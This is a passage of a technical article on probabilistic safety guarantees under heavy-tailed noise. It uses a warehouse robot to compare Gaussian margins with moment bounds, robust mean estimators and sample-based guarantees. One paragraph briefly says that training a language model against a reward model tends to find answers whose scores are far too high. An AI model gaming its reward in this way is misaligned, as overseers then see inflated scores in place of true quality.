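# Probabilistic safety guarantees for AI systems when the noise has heavy tails

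## What a probabilistic safety guarantee promises, and what a heavy tail is

A probabilistic safety guarantee is a statement that a system will satisfy some safety condition with at least a given probability. Engineers use such guarantees for robots, satellite navigation, automated vehicles and other systems that are subject to chance and whose failure they can't rule out. They often calculate the probability from an assumption about how often large errors occur, rather than by counting failures. They usually assume a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, under which very large errors are so rare that a designer can nearly ignore them. Many real quantities have heavy-tailed distributions, which means they take large values much more often than a Gaussian distribution allows. For these quantities, a guarantee based on the Gaussian can be wrong by orders of magnitude.

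### A robot that keeps its distance

A warehouse robot might be required to stay at least 50 centimetres from people. It measures the distance with a sensor, and each reading is the true distance plus a random error. A reading that is too short does little harm because the robot stops early, but one that is too long is dangerous because the robot may get too close. If the robot stops when the reading is 50 centimetres plus an extra distance m, the true distance is below 50 centimetres exactly when the error is larger than m.

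If errors can be of any size, no choice of m rules this out. So the designer asks for something weaker:

P(error > m) ≤ δ

This is a chance constraint, which requires a condition to hold with probability at least 1−δ. The failure probability δ is the highest probability of violation that the guarantee allows. The extra distance m is the margin.

To calculate m from δ, the designer has to know the shape of the error distribution. Suppose the errors are Gaussian with mean zero and a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. Then the margin is a fixed number of standard deviations for each δ: 1.64 for 5%, 2.33 for 1%, 3.09 for one in a thousand and 4.75 for one in a million. At one in a thousand, the robot stops at a reading of 81 centimetres. Because the errors are Gaussian, reducing δ to one in a million adds only another 17 centimetres.

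Robot planners in the research literature work in much the same way. Nayak and Eskandarian (2025), in *Prediction uncertainty-aware planning using deep ensembles and constrained trajectory optimisation*, steer a simulated robot among recorded pedestrians and cap the collision probability at δ. Their formula requires the expected clearance to exceed the limit by √2 · erf⁻¹(1−2δ) standard deviations, where erf is the error function, an integral of the bell curve. For a δ of one in a thousand, this is again 3.09. The Gaussian assumption enters much earlier in their planner, when each of three neural networks outputs a Gaussian forecast of a pedestrian's future position. The planner then replaces the mixture of these forecasts with a single Gaussian that has the same mean and variance, which discards any information about large errors in the mixture's shape.

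*Exact and Bounded Collision Probability for Motion Planning under Gaussian Uncertainty* (2021) describes other planners that enlarge the shapes of the robot and obstacle, most often by three standard deviations, instead of choosing δ. *Control-Ready Uncertainty for Trajectory Diffusion* (2026) allows several Gaussian forecasts for each person, one for each way the person might go. For each forecast, it replaces the disc in which a collision would happen with a half-plane that contains the disc. The probability of landing in the half-plane is never less than the probability of a collision, and it depends on a single distance, as in the warehouse, but it is still the tail probability of a Gaussian.

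All these margins depend on an accurate estimate of the spread. In an example from *Chance-Constrained Sampling-Based MPC for Collision Avoidance in Uncertain Dynamic Environments* (2025), cutting the assumed covariance of the obstacle's position to a tenth reduces the distance that satisfies the constraint from 1.72 metres to 0.86. Designers can't simply use a huge margin to be safe, either. *U-OBCA* (2026) points out that in tight spaces even small uncertainties may leave the planner with no feasible path, causing the robot to freeze.

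The guarantee also depends on which event δ covers. If δ is one in a thousand for each reading and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one violation in a thousand readings is 63%. A constraint on the whole run, or on several conditions at once, is called a joint chance constraint. Li, Kolmanovsky and Girard (2019), in *An analytical safe approximation to joint chance-constrained programming with additive Gaussian noises*, describe the common way to handle one, using Boole's inequality: the probability that at least one of several things goes wrong is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. To hold a run of a thousand readings to one in a thousand, the designer allows each reading a violation probability of one in a million. Boole's inequality needs neither independence nor Gaussian errors. But the designer must then know how likely errors are far out in the tail, at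 4.75 standard deviations if they are Gaussian, where there is the least data.

### Failure probability and confidence

Suppose the designer distrusts the Gaussian and instead tests the robot in n independent trials, none of which ends in a violation. If the true failure probability were p, the chance of seeing no violations would be (1−p)ⁿ. For p equal to one in a thousand, this chance first drops below 5% at 2,995 trials, so after that many trials without a violation, the designer can say with 95% confidence that the true failure probability is at most one in a thousand.

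That sentence contains two probabilities. The failure probability δ is how often the robot may come too close. The confidence in the test result is 1−β, where β is the chance that a robot with a failure probability above δ would have passed by luck. More trials can lower β without making the robot any safer. Also, β accounts only for chance in the sampling of trials, so if every trial took place under even lighting, the 95% confidence doesn't apply to a floor with low winter sun.

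Li and colleagues note that relying on samples makes the guarantee itself probabilistic, because the samples are random, and that the number of samples needed grows without bound as δ approaches zero. For a δ of one in a million, the warehouse engineers would need about three million clean trials. Avoiding such requirements is much of the appeal of assuming a distribution. *Scenario-Based Motion Planning with Bounded Probability of Collision* (2023) notes that planners typically have no formula for the cumulative distribution when the uncertainty is not Gaussian. Sampling is one way to plan without that formula.

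Numbers like these go into a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The warehouse robot's makers would argue that it is acceptably safe to work beside people in that building, citing the margin, the trial records and their reasons for believing the sensor error has the assumed shape.

### What counts as noise

"Noise" here means any random quantity that can make a system exceed a limit. *U-OBCA* lists perception noise, prediction error and environmental disturbances as the sources of collision risk. For the robot, these are a bad sensor reading, a pedestrian who turns unexpectedly and a wheel that slips.

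AI systems without sensors have noise too. Developers often train a language model against a reward model, a second network that scores answers in place of human judges. The gap between an answer's score and its true quality is an error, like a sensor's, and training for high scores tends to find answers whose scores are far too high. Risk can also vary between inputs. A chatbot's chance of giving a dangerous reply may be almost zero for nearly every prompt and substantial for a few. The random quantity is then the risk of the next prompt.

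### Light, sub-Gaussian and heavy tails

The tail of a distribution is its far end, described by the probability P(X > x) for large x. Only readings that are too long endanger the people in the warehouse, so only that tail matters for their safety.

Proofs about safe learning usually assume that noise is sub-Gaussian, meaning roughly that its tails are no heavier than those of some Gaussian. The lecture notes *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) give the exact condition. A variable X with mean zero is sub-Gaussian with variance proxy σ² if, for every real number s,

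E[exp(sX)] ≤ exp(σ²s²/2)

The right-hand side is the value for a Gaussian with variance σ². A bound on the tail follows quickly. For any positive s, X exceeds t exactly when exp(sX) exceeds exp(st). By Markov's inequality, a positive quantity exceeds a level with probability at most its mean divided by that level. So P(X > t) is at most exp(σ²s²/2 − st), and the best choice, s = t/σ², gives

P(X > t) ≤ exp(−t²/2σ²)

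Setting the right-hand side equal to δ gives a margin of σ√(2 ln(1/δ)). For δ = 0.001, this is 3.72σ, compared with 3.09σ for an exact Gaussian, so covering the whole sub-Gaussian family requires a modestly larger margin. The average of n independent sub-Gaussian errors satisfies the same kind of bound, with σ² divided by n.

Every bounded variable is sub-Gaussian, so the errors of real sensors, which have a finite range, satisfy the assumption. But the σ that follows from boundedness alone can be too large to give a useful guarantee. For an error confined to an interval of width w, Hoeffding's lemma gives a variance proxy of w²/4. If the robot's sensor can return anything from 0 to 10 metres, σ is 5 metres and the margin for a probability of one in a thousand is 18.6 metres, which is longer than the sensor's range. To get a usable margin, the designer must assume a much smaller σ, which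 boundedness alone does not justify.

Some distributions, such as the exponential and its two-sided version, the Laplace, are not sub-Gaussian because their tails fall only exponentially, but they still count as light-tailed. *The Fundamentals of Heavy Tails*, by Nair, Wierman and Zwart, defines a distribution as heavy-tailed if its tail is heavier than that of every exponential distribution. Equivalently, E[exp(sX)] is infinite for every positive s. The proof above then fails at the Markov step, because the mean on the right-hand side is infinite. The central tool of a sub-Gaussian safety proof therefore gives no bound when the noise is heavy-tailed.

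Usage of "heavy-tailed" varies a good deal. Nair and colleagues remark that five people from different communities may well define it in five different ways. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (Taleb, 2020) avoids the term and reserves "fat tails" for the most extreme cases.

### The tail index

The best-known heavy tails are power laws. For the Pareto distribution, the probability of exceeding x is (x/x₀)^(−α), where x₀ is the smallest possible value and α is the tail index. A smaller α means a heavier tail. When α is 3, doubling x divides the probability by eight, however large x is. In a Gaussian tail, each successive doubling divides the probability by a larger factor.

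The tail index α also determines which moments (the averages E[X], E[X²], E[X³] and so on) are finite. For a Pareto distribution, the moment of order k is finite only if k is less than α, so the variance is not finite when α is 2 or less, and the mean is not finite when α is 1 or less.

| Distribution | How P(X > x) falls for large x | Tail | Finite moments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | roughly as exp(−x²/2σ²) | light, sub-Gaussian | all |
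| Exponential | as exp(−λx) | light, not sub-Gaussian | all |
| Lognormal | roughly as exp(−(ln x)²/2s²) | heavy, not a power law | all |
| Student-t, k degrees of freedom | as x^(−k) | heavy, tail index k | orders below k |
| Pareto | as x^(−α) | heavy, tail index α | orders below α |
| Cauchy | as x^(−1) | heavy, tail index 1 | none, not even the mean |

The Student-t distribution is useful for experiments because one parameter, the degrees of freedom, controls how heavy its tails are. Taleb notes that it is the Cauchy distribution at one degree of freedom and approaches the Gaussian as the degrees of freedom grow. *Rare-event Probability Estimation via Empirical Likelihood Maximization* (2013) classes the lognormal, the distribution of a quantity whose logarithm is Gaussian, as heavy-tailed but not a power law. All of the lognormal's moments are finite, so a distribution can have finite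 variance and still be heavy-tailed.

When the variance is infinite, any sample still gives a finite standard deviation, but that figure can differ enormously from one sample to the next, so it is a poor guide to what the next sample will show. Newman's *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* explains this for the mean, and the same applies to the variance. The largest value also keeps growing with the number of readings n, in proportion to n^(1/α). With α at 1.5, a thousand times as many readings should produce a largest error about a hundred times as big. A margin of "three standard deviations" therefore has no fixed length. The sensor's finite range does eventually limit the errors, so their true variance is finite. But that limit may lie metres beyond any margin the robot could use, and below it the data behave as though there were no limit.

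According to Newman, most naturally occurring power laws have tail indices between 1 and 2. Newman reports the exponent of the density, which is one larger than the tail index. The examples are quantities such as city populations and solar flares, not sensor errors, so they don't justify assuming that a robot's noise has infinite variance. Nair and colleagues also describe how later work refuted early findings of heavy tails in the internet's structure and in the power grid.

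### Where heavy tails come from

The standard argument for assuming Gaussian noise relies on the central limit theorem, under which a sum of many small independent effects is approximately Gaussian. The argument applies only when the effects add together and each has a finite variance. Nair and colleagues point out that without finite variance, the sum can converge to a heavy-tailed distribution instead.

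Many effects multiply. If glare triples a sensor's error and a dirty lens doubles it, both together may multiply it by six. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so a product of many independent positive factors tends towards a lognormal, which has a heavy tail. A few ordinary factors can also produce a heavy tail. *Concentration Inequalities for Statistical Inference* (2020) uses products of sub-Gaussian variables as a simple example. The product of two independent Gaussians has a roughly exponential tail, but the product of three already has a heavy one.

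Feedback has a similar effect, because large values can produce larger ones. *The Fundamentals of Heavy Tails* (2022) includes the example of preferential attachment, in which new links in a network go mostly to the nodes that already have many. A robot that has misjudged its position may match the next landmark wrongly and increase the error.

The most likely source of heavy tails in the warehouse is perhaps a mixture of ordinary and rare conditions. Suppose the sensor's errors are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, except in one reading in a hundred, when low sun hits the lens and the standard deviation is 50 centimetres. If the standard deviation could vary continuously and without limit, the mixture could have a true power-law tail, which is how the Student-t arises. With only two conditions, the mixture is light-tailed by the formal definition, and even sub-Gaussian,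 because its tail eventually falls like that of the wider Gaussian. But the formal definition concerns the limit of arbitrarily large errors, and the robot's margin is less than a metre. Practically every error above 50 centimetres comes from the low-sun readings, and an engineer who tested on a cloudy day would have seen none of them.

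## How far a Gaussian guarantee is off when the tail is heavier

An engineer can know the mean and standard deviation of a sensor's errors quite well and still be wrong about the shape of their distribution. Designers sometimes use a Gaussian even when they know the distribution isn't one. *MASTO* (2026) plans spacecraft trajectories that can survive missed engine firings, and limits the probability that the thrust command exceeds its bound. Its designers acknowledge that the commands aren't Gaussian, but they use a Gaussian with the same mean and variance because the alternative was too conservative and the spacecraft nearly always stays in its normal mode. The resulting error in the guarantee depends mostly on how small δ is.

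### The robot with Student-t errors

Suppose the warehouse robot's sensor errors still have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, and the designer still sets the margin by the Gaussian rule. But the errors now follow a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom, whose tail index is 3. The standard form of this distribution has a variance of 3, so dividing by √3 gives an error X with a variance of one and the density 2/(π(1+x²)²). Integrating the density from m to infinity gives the true failure probability for a margin of m standard deviations:

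P(X > m) = 1/2 − (1/π)·[arctan m + m/(1+m²)]

For an intended δ of one in a thousand, the Gaussian rule sets m at 3.09, and the formula gives 0.0064. The table repeats the calculation for other values of δ, and its last column gives the margin needed to achieve each intended δ.

| Intended δ | Gaussian margin (standard deviations) | True failure probability | True ÷ intended | Margin needed (standard deviations) |
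|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.64 | 0.033 | 0.65 | 1.36 |
| 0.01 | 2.33 | 0.014 | 1.4 | 2.62 |
| 0.001 | 3.09 | 0.0064 | 6.4 | 5.90 |
| 0.0001 | 3.72 | 0.0038 | 38 | 12.8 |
| 0.00001 | 4.26 | 0.0026 | 260 | 27.7 |
| 0.000001 | 4.75 | 0.0019 | 1,900 | 59.6 |

At 5%, the robot is safer than its designer intended. The two distributions have the same variance, but the Student-t gets much of its variance from a few very large errors, so its ordinary errors must be smaller. About 82% of its errors lie within one standard deviation, compared with 68% for a Gaussian. Taleb likewise describes how fattening a Gaussian's tails at constant variance adds probability to the centre and the far tails and removes it from the "shoulders" between them.

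The two tails cross at about 2.1 standard deviations, where δ is 0.018. For any smaller δ the Gaussian margin is too short, and the error grows quickly as δ shrinks. Tightening δ from one in a thousand to one in a million reduces the true failure probability only by a factor of 3.4, rather than the expected 1,000.

With five degrees of freedom instead of three, a failure probability intended to be one in a million is actually about 0.0008, and with ten it is about 0.0002. The sensor that misreads in low sun gives a similar result, although its errors are formally sub-Gaussian. Its overall standard deviation is 11.1 centimetres, so the Gaussian margin for a one-in-a-million failure probability is 53 centimetres. Low sun affects one reading in a hundred, and the errors in those readings exceed the margin about 14% of the time, so the true failure probability is about 0.0014.

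### The margin that would have been enough

To achieve one in a million under the Student-t, the designer needs a margin of about 60 standard deviations instead of 4.75. The robot would have to stop at a reading of almost six and a half metres, which is useless in most warehouses. (A margin that works for every distribution with this variance has to be larger still.)

The difference comes from how the margin m grows as δ shrinks. For a Gaussian, it grows only roughly like √(2 ln(1/δ)). For a power law, setting the tail probability C·m^(−α) equal to δ gives m = (C/δ)^(1/α). When α is 3, each thousandfold reduction in δ multiplies the margin by ten.

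In *Stochastic MPC under Heavy-Tailed Disturbances*, Ye and Tang (2026) derive the same growth rate for controllers that repeatedly plan a few steps ahead. They also prove that no stabilising feedback can make the tail lighter in a linear system. Feedback can reduce the constant C, and with it the margin, but it doesn't change the index α. In their simulations with Student-t disturbances, Gaussian margins led to more violations than margins based on the tail index, about six times as many in a chemical process and about ten times as many for a wheeled robot passing an obstacle.

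### A standard deviation from a short test

This section has so far assumed that the designer knows the standard deviation exactly. In practice, the designer estimates it from data, and when the tails are heavy, an estimate from a short test is usually too low.

For the Student-t errors, 36% of the variance comes from the largest 1% of errors, those beyond 3.4 standard deviations in either direction. A test of 100 readings has a 37% chance of containing no such error, in which case the estimated standard deviation is around 8 centimetres instead of 10. For a Gaussian, the largest 1% of errors contribute only 8% of the variance, and the estimate from a test without them is still about 9.6 centimetres.

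The sample variance is usually too low, and it is right on average only because an occasional test contains a huge error and gives far too high a value. Taleb explains these large swings by noting that if an error has tail index α, its square has tail index α/2. When α is 3, the squared errors have a tail index of 1.5 and therefore infinite variance, so their average converges very slowly.

With a standard deviation of 8 centimetres, the designer's margin for one in a million gives a true failure probability of 0.0035 instead of 0.0019, a small increase given that 0.0019 was already 1,900 times the target. The effect at 5% is perhaps more important in practice. The true probability rises from 0.033 to about 0.053, which is above the 5% target, so the Gaussian rule is safe at mild δ only if the standard deviation is known well.

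### The largest error in a long run

The margins in the table also show how large an error to expect in a long run. Among N independent errors, on average one exceeds the level c at which N·P(X > c) = 1. This level is the margin for δ = 1/N. Mikosch and Yslas (2019) use the same condition in *Gumbel and Fréchet convergence of the maxima of independent random walks* to set the scale of the largest value. For a Gaussian, c grows like √(2 ln N), far more slowly than for a power law, where it grows like N^(1/α).

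In a thousand readings, the largest Gaussian error will be around 31 centimetres and the largest Student-t error around 59 centimetres. In a million readings, these rise to 48 centimetres and about six metres. An engineer who uses the worst of a thousand readings to predict the worst of the next million will therefore be about right if the errors are Gaussian, but too low by a factor of ten if they follow this Student-t distribution.

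The largest error is also less predictable with a heavier tail. When α is 3, the largest error in a million readings has a 12% chance of being more than twice its typical size of six metres. For a Gaussian, the chance of it being more than twice its typical 48 centimetres is practically zero.

A very large error is evidence about the distribution. Taleb argues that if the only candidates are a Gaussian and a power law, a deviation of six standard deviations points to the power law. In the robot's case, a reading is too long by six standard deviations about once in a billion readings under the Gaussian and once in a thousand under the Student-t. An engineer who had thought the Gaussian a thousand times more likely should, after one such reading, think the Student-t nearly a thousand times more likely. The same inference applies to banks' reports of losses of 25 standard deviations.

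Guarantees that cover a whole run are affected most. The designer allowed each reading a one-in-a-million chance of a violation, so that the chance of any violation in a run of a thousand readings would be at most one in a thousand. If the errors are Student-t and independent, the chance of at least one violation in the run with the Gaussian margin is 85%.

Real violations may come in clusters. Ye and Tang show that this happens even when disturbances are independent, because a large disturbance takes several steps to die away. If clusters averaged two violations each, the chance of at least one violation in the run would fall to about 61%, which is still hundreds of times the intended value.

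### How bad a violation is

The failure probability δ weights all violations equally, whether a robot comes one centimetre too close or hits somebody. The average overshoot, which is the average amount by which the error exceeds the margin when it does exceed it, therefore matters too.

For a Gaussian with a standard deviation of one, the density at a small distance y past the margin m falls roughly like exp(−my). The overshoot is therefore roughly exponential with a mean of 1/m, so it shrinks as the margin grows. For a Pareto tail with exponent α, an error that has passed m also passes x with probability (x/m)^(−α). Integrating this from m to infinity gives an average overshoot of m/(α−1), which grows in proportion to the margin and is half the margin when α is 3.

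The Gaussian margin for a one-in-a-million chance of violation is 47.5 centimetres. When a Gaussian error exceeds this margin, it does so by 2 centimetres on average, so the robot stops 48 centimetres from the person instead of 50, and probably nobody notices. Student-t errors exceed the same margin far more often than the designer intended, and by 24 centimetres on average. In about one violation in eight, the excess is more than 50 centimetres, so the robot reaches the person before it stops.

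Statisticians call the average overshoot the mean excess and use its trend to recognise heavy tails. According to *Consistency bands for the mean excess function* (2015), as the threshold rises, the mean excess tends to infinity for heavy-tailed distributions, stays constant for the exponential and falls to zero for light-tailed ones. *A Discussion on Mean Excess Plots* (2009) describes treating a straight rising line in a plot of mean excess against threshold as evidence of a power-law tail with finite mean. However, *Are your data really Pareto distributed?* (2013) warns that the mean excess is extremely sensitive to the largest few observations.

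### One large error or many small ones

Many safety margins must cover a sum of errors. For example, when a robot tracks its position by counting wheel turns, wheel slip adds a small error at every step, and the designer needs to know how the total could become dangerous.

Taleb compares two ways for the sum of two Gaussian errors to reach six times the standard deviation of one error. The probability that both errors exceed three standard deviations is 1.8 in a million. The probability that a single error exceeds six is about one in a billion, which makes the first case roughly 1,800 times as likely. With Student-t errors, the single large error is instead about 20 times as likely as the pair. The comparison is simplified, since two errors can add up to six in other ways. *A note on limiting behaviour of constrained sums of two variables* (2015) describes the same contrast, that when a heavy-tailed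 sum is large, usually one term is large, while light-tailed terms tend to contribute equally.

The general version, often called the principle of a single big jump, holds for independent errors from a "subexponential" distribution, a class that includes the power laws and the lognormal. For a large enough x,

P(X₁ + … + Xₙ > x) ≈ n·P(X > x) ≈ P(largest of the n errors > x)

*The Single Big Jump Principle in Physical Modelling* (2018) points out that a physical limit, such as a finite speed, eventually cuts off the far tail. The robot's wheels, for example, can't slip further than they turn. Below such a limit, the principle has two consequences for a designer.

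The designer should look for different causes of failure depending on the tail. If the errors are Gaussian, a dangerous total error usually builds up from many moderate errors in the same direction, which a monitor may catch in time. If they are heavy-tailed, it usually comes from one event, such as a wheel crossing an oil patch, and there may be no warning.

A single heavy-tailed source also makes the combined error heavy-tailed. Taleb notes that the tail index of a sum is the smallest index among its terms. Combining a heavy-tailed sensor with five light-tailed ones in a weighted average shrinks its errors, but the combined error still has that sensor's tail index.

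### When the Gaussian is good enough

At mild δ, the Gaussian rule does little harm if the designer knows the standard deviation well. It is also safe for many bounded errors. If the sensor's errors are uniform with the same standard deviation of 10 centimetres, they never exceed 17.3 centimetres, and the Gaussian margin is larger than this for any δ below 4%. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control for Sub-Gaussian Noise* (2025) extends Gaussian methods to sub-Gaussian noise, including bounded errors, on the grounds that real noise is often not Gaussian.

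The warehouse sensor's ten-metre range is too wide to help. Cutting off the Student-t there would barely change the failure probability of 0.0019.

The central limit theorem is the standard argument for Gaussian noise. It guarantees only that the probability of exceeding any fixed number of standard deviations approaches the Gaussian value as the number of terms n grows. It does not guarantee anything about the ratio of the true probability to the Gaussian one far out in the tail, which is the ratio that matters for a strict δ.

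For light-tailed terms, Mikosch and Yslas cite a theorem by Petrov under which the ratio approaches one if the margin grows more slowly than n^(1/6) standard deviations, or n^(1/4) if the errors are symmetric. For 10,000 terms, n^(1/6) is only 4.6. The sum of 100 independent exponential errors, which are light-tailed but lopsided, exceeds the Gaussian margin for one in a thousand with a probability of 2.2 in a thousand, and the margin for one in a million with a probability of 14 in a million. With 10,000 terms, the second probability falls to about 1.4 in a million. Averaging many light-tailed errors therefore justifies the Gaussian, but a smaller δ requires more terms.

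Heavy-tailed terms are different. For power laws with α above 2, a theorem by Nagaev, also in Mikosch and Yslas, says that for a sum of n independent errors with mean zero and variance one,

P(X₁ + … + Xₙ > x) ≈ P(Z > x/√n) + n·P(X > x)

where Z is a standard Gaussian. The first term is the central limit theorem's answer, and the second is the chance of a single large error. The first dominates in the centre and the second far out. They change places at about √((α−2) ln n) standard deviations of the sum, a boundary that also appears in a restatement of the theorem in *Large deviations for the branching random walk with heavy-tailed associated random walk* (2026). With α at 3, the boundary is 2.1 standard deviations for a hundred terms and 3.7 for a million. A guarantee at 4.75 standard deviations lies beyond it in both cases.

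Suppose the robot averages its readings before deciding whether to stop, and the designer sets the margin at 4.75 standard deviations of the average, aiming for a failure probability of one in a million. By Nagaev's formula, the true probability is about 200 in a million for 100 readings, 21 in a million for 10,000 readings and 3 in a million for a million readings.

Averaging 100 readings still helps, because it reduces the standard deviation from 10 centimetres to 1. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026) rely on this in *Escaping the Diversity Trap in Robotic Manipulation via Anchor-Centric Adaptation*, where a robot learns from repeated demonstrations. They assume sub-Gaussian noise and an expected error that shrinks like 1/√n. For a simple average, that rate requires only a finite variance, so it can still hold when the tails are heavier. A bound on the probability of a rare, large error would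 depend much more on the sub-Gaussian assumption.

All these results require independent errors, and low sun on the lens would affect every reading taken in the same second.

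## Guarantees that do not assume Gaussian noise

A designer who calculates a Gaussian margin assumes the full distribution of the noise, although the data may support only a few facts about it, such as its variance. The designer can instead use a margin that works for every distribution consistent with those facts. With fewer facts, the designer needs a larger margin or more test data.

### Margins from the variance and higher moments

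Suppose the designer of the warehouse robot knows only that the sensor error X has mean zero and standard deviation σ. For any positive b, whenever X is at least m, (X + b)² is at least (m + b)². Markov's inequality then bounds the probability by (σ² + b²)/(m + b)², which is smallest when b = σ²/m. This gives Cantelli's inequality:

P(X ≥ m) ≤ σ²/(σ² + m²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ gives a margin of σ√((1−δ)/δ). This is about 10 standard deviations when δ is 1% and 1,000 when δ is one in a million. The robot would need a margin of 100 metres in the second case.

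No smaller margin works for every distribution with this variance. For example, a sensor that nearly always reads 0.1 millimetres short, but reads 100 metres too long once in a million times, has a mean error of zero and a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. The robot's sensor can't make an error that large because its range is ten metres, but a ten-metre margin would also be useless in a warehouse.

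The rule is practical when δ is not too small. Caserta, García Romero and Vaquero (2026), in *A Robust Chance Constrained Approach to Surgery Scheduling*, use it to decide how much extra time to reserve for each operation. Allowing a 20% chance of overrunning requires a buffer of only two standard deviations. In a back-test on records from a Madrid hospital, their schedules had 97% fewer delays of over 90 minutes than schedules based on average durations. The average-based schedules had no buffers, so the result doesn't show that Cantelli's buffers are better than others. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) applies the inequality to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, to limit the chance that a run's total cost exceeds a cap.

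The designer still needs the variance and usually has to estimate it from samples, as *Data-Driven Moment-Based Distributionally Robust Chance-Constrained Optimization* (2021) points out. A small error in the estimate weakens Cantelli's guarantee only slightly. If the designer uses a standard deviation of 8 centimetres when the true value is 10, the guaranteed failure probability rises from 1 to 1.6 in a million. But an estimate from a short test can be much further off, and if the variance is infinite there is no guarantee.

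Higher moments give smaller margins. *Evaluating Probabilities Without Model Risk* (Del Castillo and Puig, 2025) applies Markov's inequality to the k-th power of a variable to show that its tail falls at least as fast as x^(−k). With the fourth power, the margin is σ(κ/δ)^(1/4), where κ is the kurtosis, E[X⁴]/σ⁴. The kurtosis is 3 for a Gaussian and 9 for a Student-t with five degrees of freedom, and the table uses 9.

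| δ | Gaussian | Sub-Gaussian | Kurtosis of 9 | Variance only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.64 | 2.45 | 3.66 | 4.36 |
| 0.01 | 2.33 | 3.03 | 5.48 | 9.95 |
| 0.001 | 3.09 | 3.72 | 9.74 | 31.6 |
| 0.000001 | 4.75 | 5.26 | 54.8 | 1,000 |

Margins are in standard deviations, except in the sub-Gaussian column, where the unit is the square root of the variance proxy.

In *Safe Learning of Uncertain Environments*, Farokhi, Leong and colleagues (2021) find a similar gain for a controller that learns the covariance of Gaussian noise while it runs. By their formulas, after 100 observations in one dimension, a bound from second moments requires 32 estimated standard deviations for a δ of one in a thousand, while a bound from fourth moments requires 6.9. They also extend their approach to non-Gaussian noise.

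But a finite fourth moment is an assumption about the tail. The Student-t errors with three degrees of freedom in the previous section don't have one, so the fourth-moment bound gives no margin for them. A sample can't show whether the noise has a finite fourth moment, because the sample's fourth moment is always finite and depends even more on the largest few readings than the sample variance does.

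Sub-Gaussian noise is a much stronger assumption. All moments are then finite, and the margin again grows only like √(2 ln(1/δ)). *Stochastic Model Predictive Control for Sub-Gaussian Noise* allows the noise to change over time and to depend on the past, as when a camera's error depends on where the robot is. It requires each error, given the past, to have mean zero and a known variance proxy. *Model Predictive Control with High-Probability Safety Guarantee for Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2025) also assumes sub-Gaussian noise.

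For the sensor that misreads in low sun, a proxy based on the low-sun spread of 50 centimetres gives a margin of 2.6 metres at one in a million, while 1.9 metres is needed. The guarantee therefore holds, but the designer has to know about low sun to choose this proxy. The guarantee would also fail if low sun made several readings in a row too long, because their errors would no longer have mean zero given the past.

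### Averages that resist large errors

The robot could also stand still and average n readings before moving. The margin then has to cover the error of the average, and δ is the probability that this error is larger than the margin. Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), in *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions*, review what a finite variance guarantees in this case. For the ordinary average, Chebyshev's inequality gives a margin of

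σ/√(nδ)

With 1,000 readings and a δ of one in a million, the bound is 3.2 metres, although the standard deviation of the average is only 3 millimetres. Some distributions nearly reach this bound. If one reading in a billion were too long by 3.2 kilometres, about one in a million batches of 1,000 would contain such a reading, which would shift the batch's average by 3.2 metres.

The median-of-means estimator avoids this by splitting the readings into k blocks, averaging each block and taking the median of the averages. If each block has b readings, Chebyshev's inequality puts its average within 2σ/√b of the truth with probability at least 3/4. The median can be further off only if at least half of the blocks are. Since each block is that far off with probability at most a quarter, and the blocks are independent, the chance of this is at most exp(−k/8). Choosing k = 8 ln(1/δ) gives a margin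 of

σ√(32 ln(1/δ)/n)

For a δ of one in a million, this requires 111 blocks. With nine readings in each block, the margin is 6.7 centimetres, and one enormous reading can distort only one block.

Catoni's estimator gives an even smaller margin. The ordinary average is the value y for which the differences between the readings and y add up to zero. Catoni first passes each difference through a function that is nearly linear near zero but grows only logarithmically, so a huge reading has little more influence than a large one. The margin is then about σ√(2 ln(2/δ)/n), or 1.7 centimetres for the robot. At a failure probability of one in a million, the margin is nearly 190 times smaller than the one guaranteed for the ordinary average, compared with 48 times smaller for median-of-means. Lugosi and Mendelson also prove that no estimator can guarantee a margin below σ√(ln(1/δ)/n) for every distribution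 with variance σ².

Both estimators need δ in advance, and Catoni's also needs the variance or an upper bound on it. Lugosi and Mendelson reproduce a proof that no single estimator can achieve this accuracy at widely different values of δ if finite variance is the only assumption. Median-of-means still works when the variance is infinite, but its error shrinks more slowly as readings are added. With a tail index of 1.5, halving the error takes roughly eight times as many readings, compared with four times as many when the variance is finite. If low sun lengthens all thousand readings, it biases every block's mean upward, and taking the median does not correct this.

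These margins all contain σ, which the designer may not know. This problem has no general solution. Bahadur and Savage proved in 1956 that no procedure can give a useful confidence interval for the mean of every distribution with a finite mean. To see why, take any distribution and, with a tiny probability p, replace its value with c/p. This raises the mean by about c. If p is small enough, a sample of n readings almost certainly contains no replaced value, so the data look the same. An interval that is valid for both distributions must therefore usually contain both means. Since c can be any number, the interval must usually be infinitely long.

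The modified distribution can also have a finite variance, so knowing that the variance is finite isn't enough. The designer needs an upper bound on the variance or some other limit on the tail. A sensor with a range of ten metres has such a limit. To shift the mean error by one centimetre, errors of ten metres would have to occur about once in a thousand readings, and a test of several thousand readings would probably reveal them. Gösgens, van Parys and Zwart (2026), in *Large and Moderate Deviations for Conservative Tail-Index Estimation*, use a similar construction for the tail index, changing the distribution only at values so extreme that the sample is unlikely to include them.

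### Counting violations

An error of three kilometres can greatly change a mean, but it counts as only one violation. A test with no violations therefore supports a guarantee whatever the noise looks like. At 95% confidence, 2,995 clean trials supported a failure probability of at most one in a thousand. In general, n clean trials support a bound of about 3/n, because (1−3/n)ⁿ is about 5%. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9999% increases the bound only to about 13.8/n.

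The designer can use the same rule to choose a margin by recording n errors and taking the largest. Del Castillo and Puig show that for any continuous distribution, the chance that the next error exceeds this margin is at most 3/n, with 95% confidence. In 2,995 readings, the largest error will be around 34 centimetres if the errors are Gaussian and 86 centimetres if they follow the Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom. In both cases, the failure probability is at most one in a thousand at the same confidence.

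The scenario approach extends this to designs with several adjustable quantities, such as a robot's speed and its distance from each wall. The designer draws N samples of the noise and finds the cheapest design that satisfies the constraint for all of them. Mathiesen, Romao and colleagues (2024), in *A data-driven approach for safety quantification of non-linear stochastic systems*, restate the main theorem. If the constraint is convex in the d adjustable quantities and the best design exists and is unique, the chance β that its true failure probability exceeds δ satisfies

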